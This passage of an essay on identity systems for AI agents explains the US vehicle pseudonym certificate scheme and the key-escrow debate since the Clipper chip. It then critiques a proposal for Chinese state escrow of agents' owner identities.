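### Certificates for connected vehicles

An American certificate system for cars shows how far a system can separate the parties that issue pseudonyms. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed several times a second so that nearby cars can avoid a collision. Other cars need to know that a message is genuine, but a car with one permanent certificate would be easy to follow. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which was developed with the US Department of Transportation to solve this problem.

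Each car receives a batch of certificates that contain no name, for example 20 for each week, or 1,040 a year, and switches between them as it drives. Several organisations share the job of issuing them. A registration authority knows which car is asking but cannot see the finished certificates. A certificate authority signs them, but it receives requests from many cars mixed together and cannot tell which car each one is for.

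The system must still be able to exclude a car that broadcasts false positions. With 20 certificates a week, a list of every certificate the car might use would soon become too long to send to other cars. Two linkage authorities solve this by hiding a connection between the car's certificates. Each authority has its own secret seed for the car, and replaces it each week with a hash of the previous one:

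s(i) = H(s(i − 1))

For certificate j in week i, each authority uses its seed to compute a random-looking number, p₁ or p₂. The certificate authority combines them into a linkage value and puts it in the certificate:

v = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If p₁ is 1011 and p₂ is 0110, then v is 1101. An authority that knows only p₁ cannot recognise the certificate, because without p₂ every value of v is possible.

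When enough cars report false messages from one vehicle, a misbehaviour authority works with the other organisations to trace the certificate back to the two seeds. It then publishes both seeds for the current week. Other cars can then compute the vehicle's linkage values for that week and all later weeks, and ignore its messages. Nobody can compute earlier values, because the hash cannot be run backwards, so the vehicle's past journeys stay unlinked. However, anyone can now follow its later broadcasts.

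This protects privacy more than the Chinese system does in two ways. The car's identifier changes constantly, while a Chinese agent has one address for every service. Publishing the seeds also exposes only the car's future identifiers, while the Center can link an agent's whole past to its owner's other agents. An agent that other agents need to find must have a stable address, but an agent that only makes outgoing calls, such as one that books hotels, does not, and could use a new certificate for each service.

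However, the vehicle system does not give a victim anyone to sue, because it was built to remove faulty or malicious devices, not to find their owners. Its privacy protection also depends on the organisations that run it staying separate. If one company ran both linkage authorities, it could link a car's certificates by itself. Even if they do stay separate, a dense network of roadside receivers could sometimes follow a car through a change of certificate, because the car reappears under a new one at the same place and speed.

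### The exceptional-access objection

Many computer scientists object to any system designed to let governments get around its privacy protections. The dispute goes back to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each have kept half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen. Few people wanted the chip, and the government dropped the plan.

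*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that systems of this kind would make communications less secure and more expensive for everyone. Many of the same experts wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) after American and British officials again called for access to encrypted messages. They cited Greece, where intruders had used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people.

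He and colleagues divide this objection into three parts and reply to each. The first part is that stored keys or names create a single valuable target for thieves. They reply that their system has no such target, because someone who breaks into one agency gets only half a link.

Splitting the records is an improvement over keeping one database, but the Center's half is still worth stealing. It shows which agents belong to the same person, and the behaviour of those agents may reveal who that person is. The Clipper chip's keys would also have been split between two agencies, and that did not satisfy its critics. But those keys could decrypt the content of calls, while both halves of the Chinese system together reveal only who owns an agent. The content stays with the services, vendors and owners.

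The second part is complexity, because extra ways of gaining access add code and procedures that can fail. He and colleagues reply that they separated existing institutions instead of inventing a new cryptographic protocol, and claim only to have partly answered the concern. The connector weakens their reply further, because every registered agent uses the same state-supplied software on its owner's device, so a flaw in it could affect all of them.

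Third, once a country has built the means of access, they become normal, and other governments will ask for the same. He and colleagues accept that their design does not solve this problem.

They also dispute that untraceable anonymity is available at all. They argue that banks everywhere must identify remote customers, and that a system in which no one could ever trace an agent would provide "immunity" instead of accountability. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants agents to open bank accounts anonymously, but it does not show that an agent comparing hotel prices needs an escrowed name, since the law does not require a person to give a name for that either.

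### Companies or the state as the greater threat

He and colleagues propose choosing a design based on who is more likely to misuse the owner's identity. If companies are the greater threat, the state should hold the names, because escrow keeps them from the companies. If the state is the greater threat, owners should hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose, as in the EU's identity wallet.

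Actions with serious legal consequences also strengthen the case for a design that can always identify a defendant, because a person who controls their own credentials can refuse to disclose anything. If courts do not credibly limit the tracing authority, escrow is the wrong choice, even where companies are a serious threat.

The rule requires one answer per country, but the threat varies with the person and the task. A patient may fear that an insurer will learn about a clinic visit, while a protest organiser using the same kind of agent may fear the police. A country could let people choose escrow for some agents and anonymous credentials for others, but services would have to be willing to accept either.

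He and colleagues decline to apply their rule fully to China. They state that the authorities there can lawfully compel both agencies, but they leave it to legal experts to judge whether the courts restrain those authorities and whether companies or the state are the greater threat. Their caution is understandable, since several of them work for the Chinese government, but their third condition decides whether the system should exist. A reader who doubts that Chinese courts can refuse the police must conclude from their rule that the system should not exist.

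They expect the rule to divide agents along national lines. A country whose courts limit tracing should refuse requests from one whose courts do not, unless the request meets the stricter country's standards, so an escrowed identity would be much less useful across borders. No agreement exists for recognising agent identities between countries. If an agent registered in China booked the New York suite, the hotel might be able to check the proof that a verified person owned the agent, but an American court could not order the State Information Center to identify that person.
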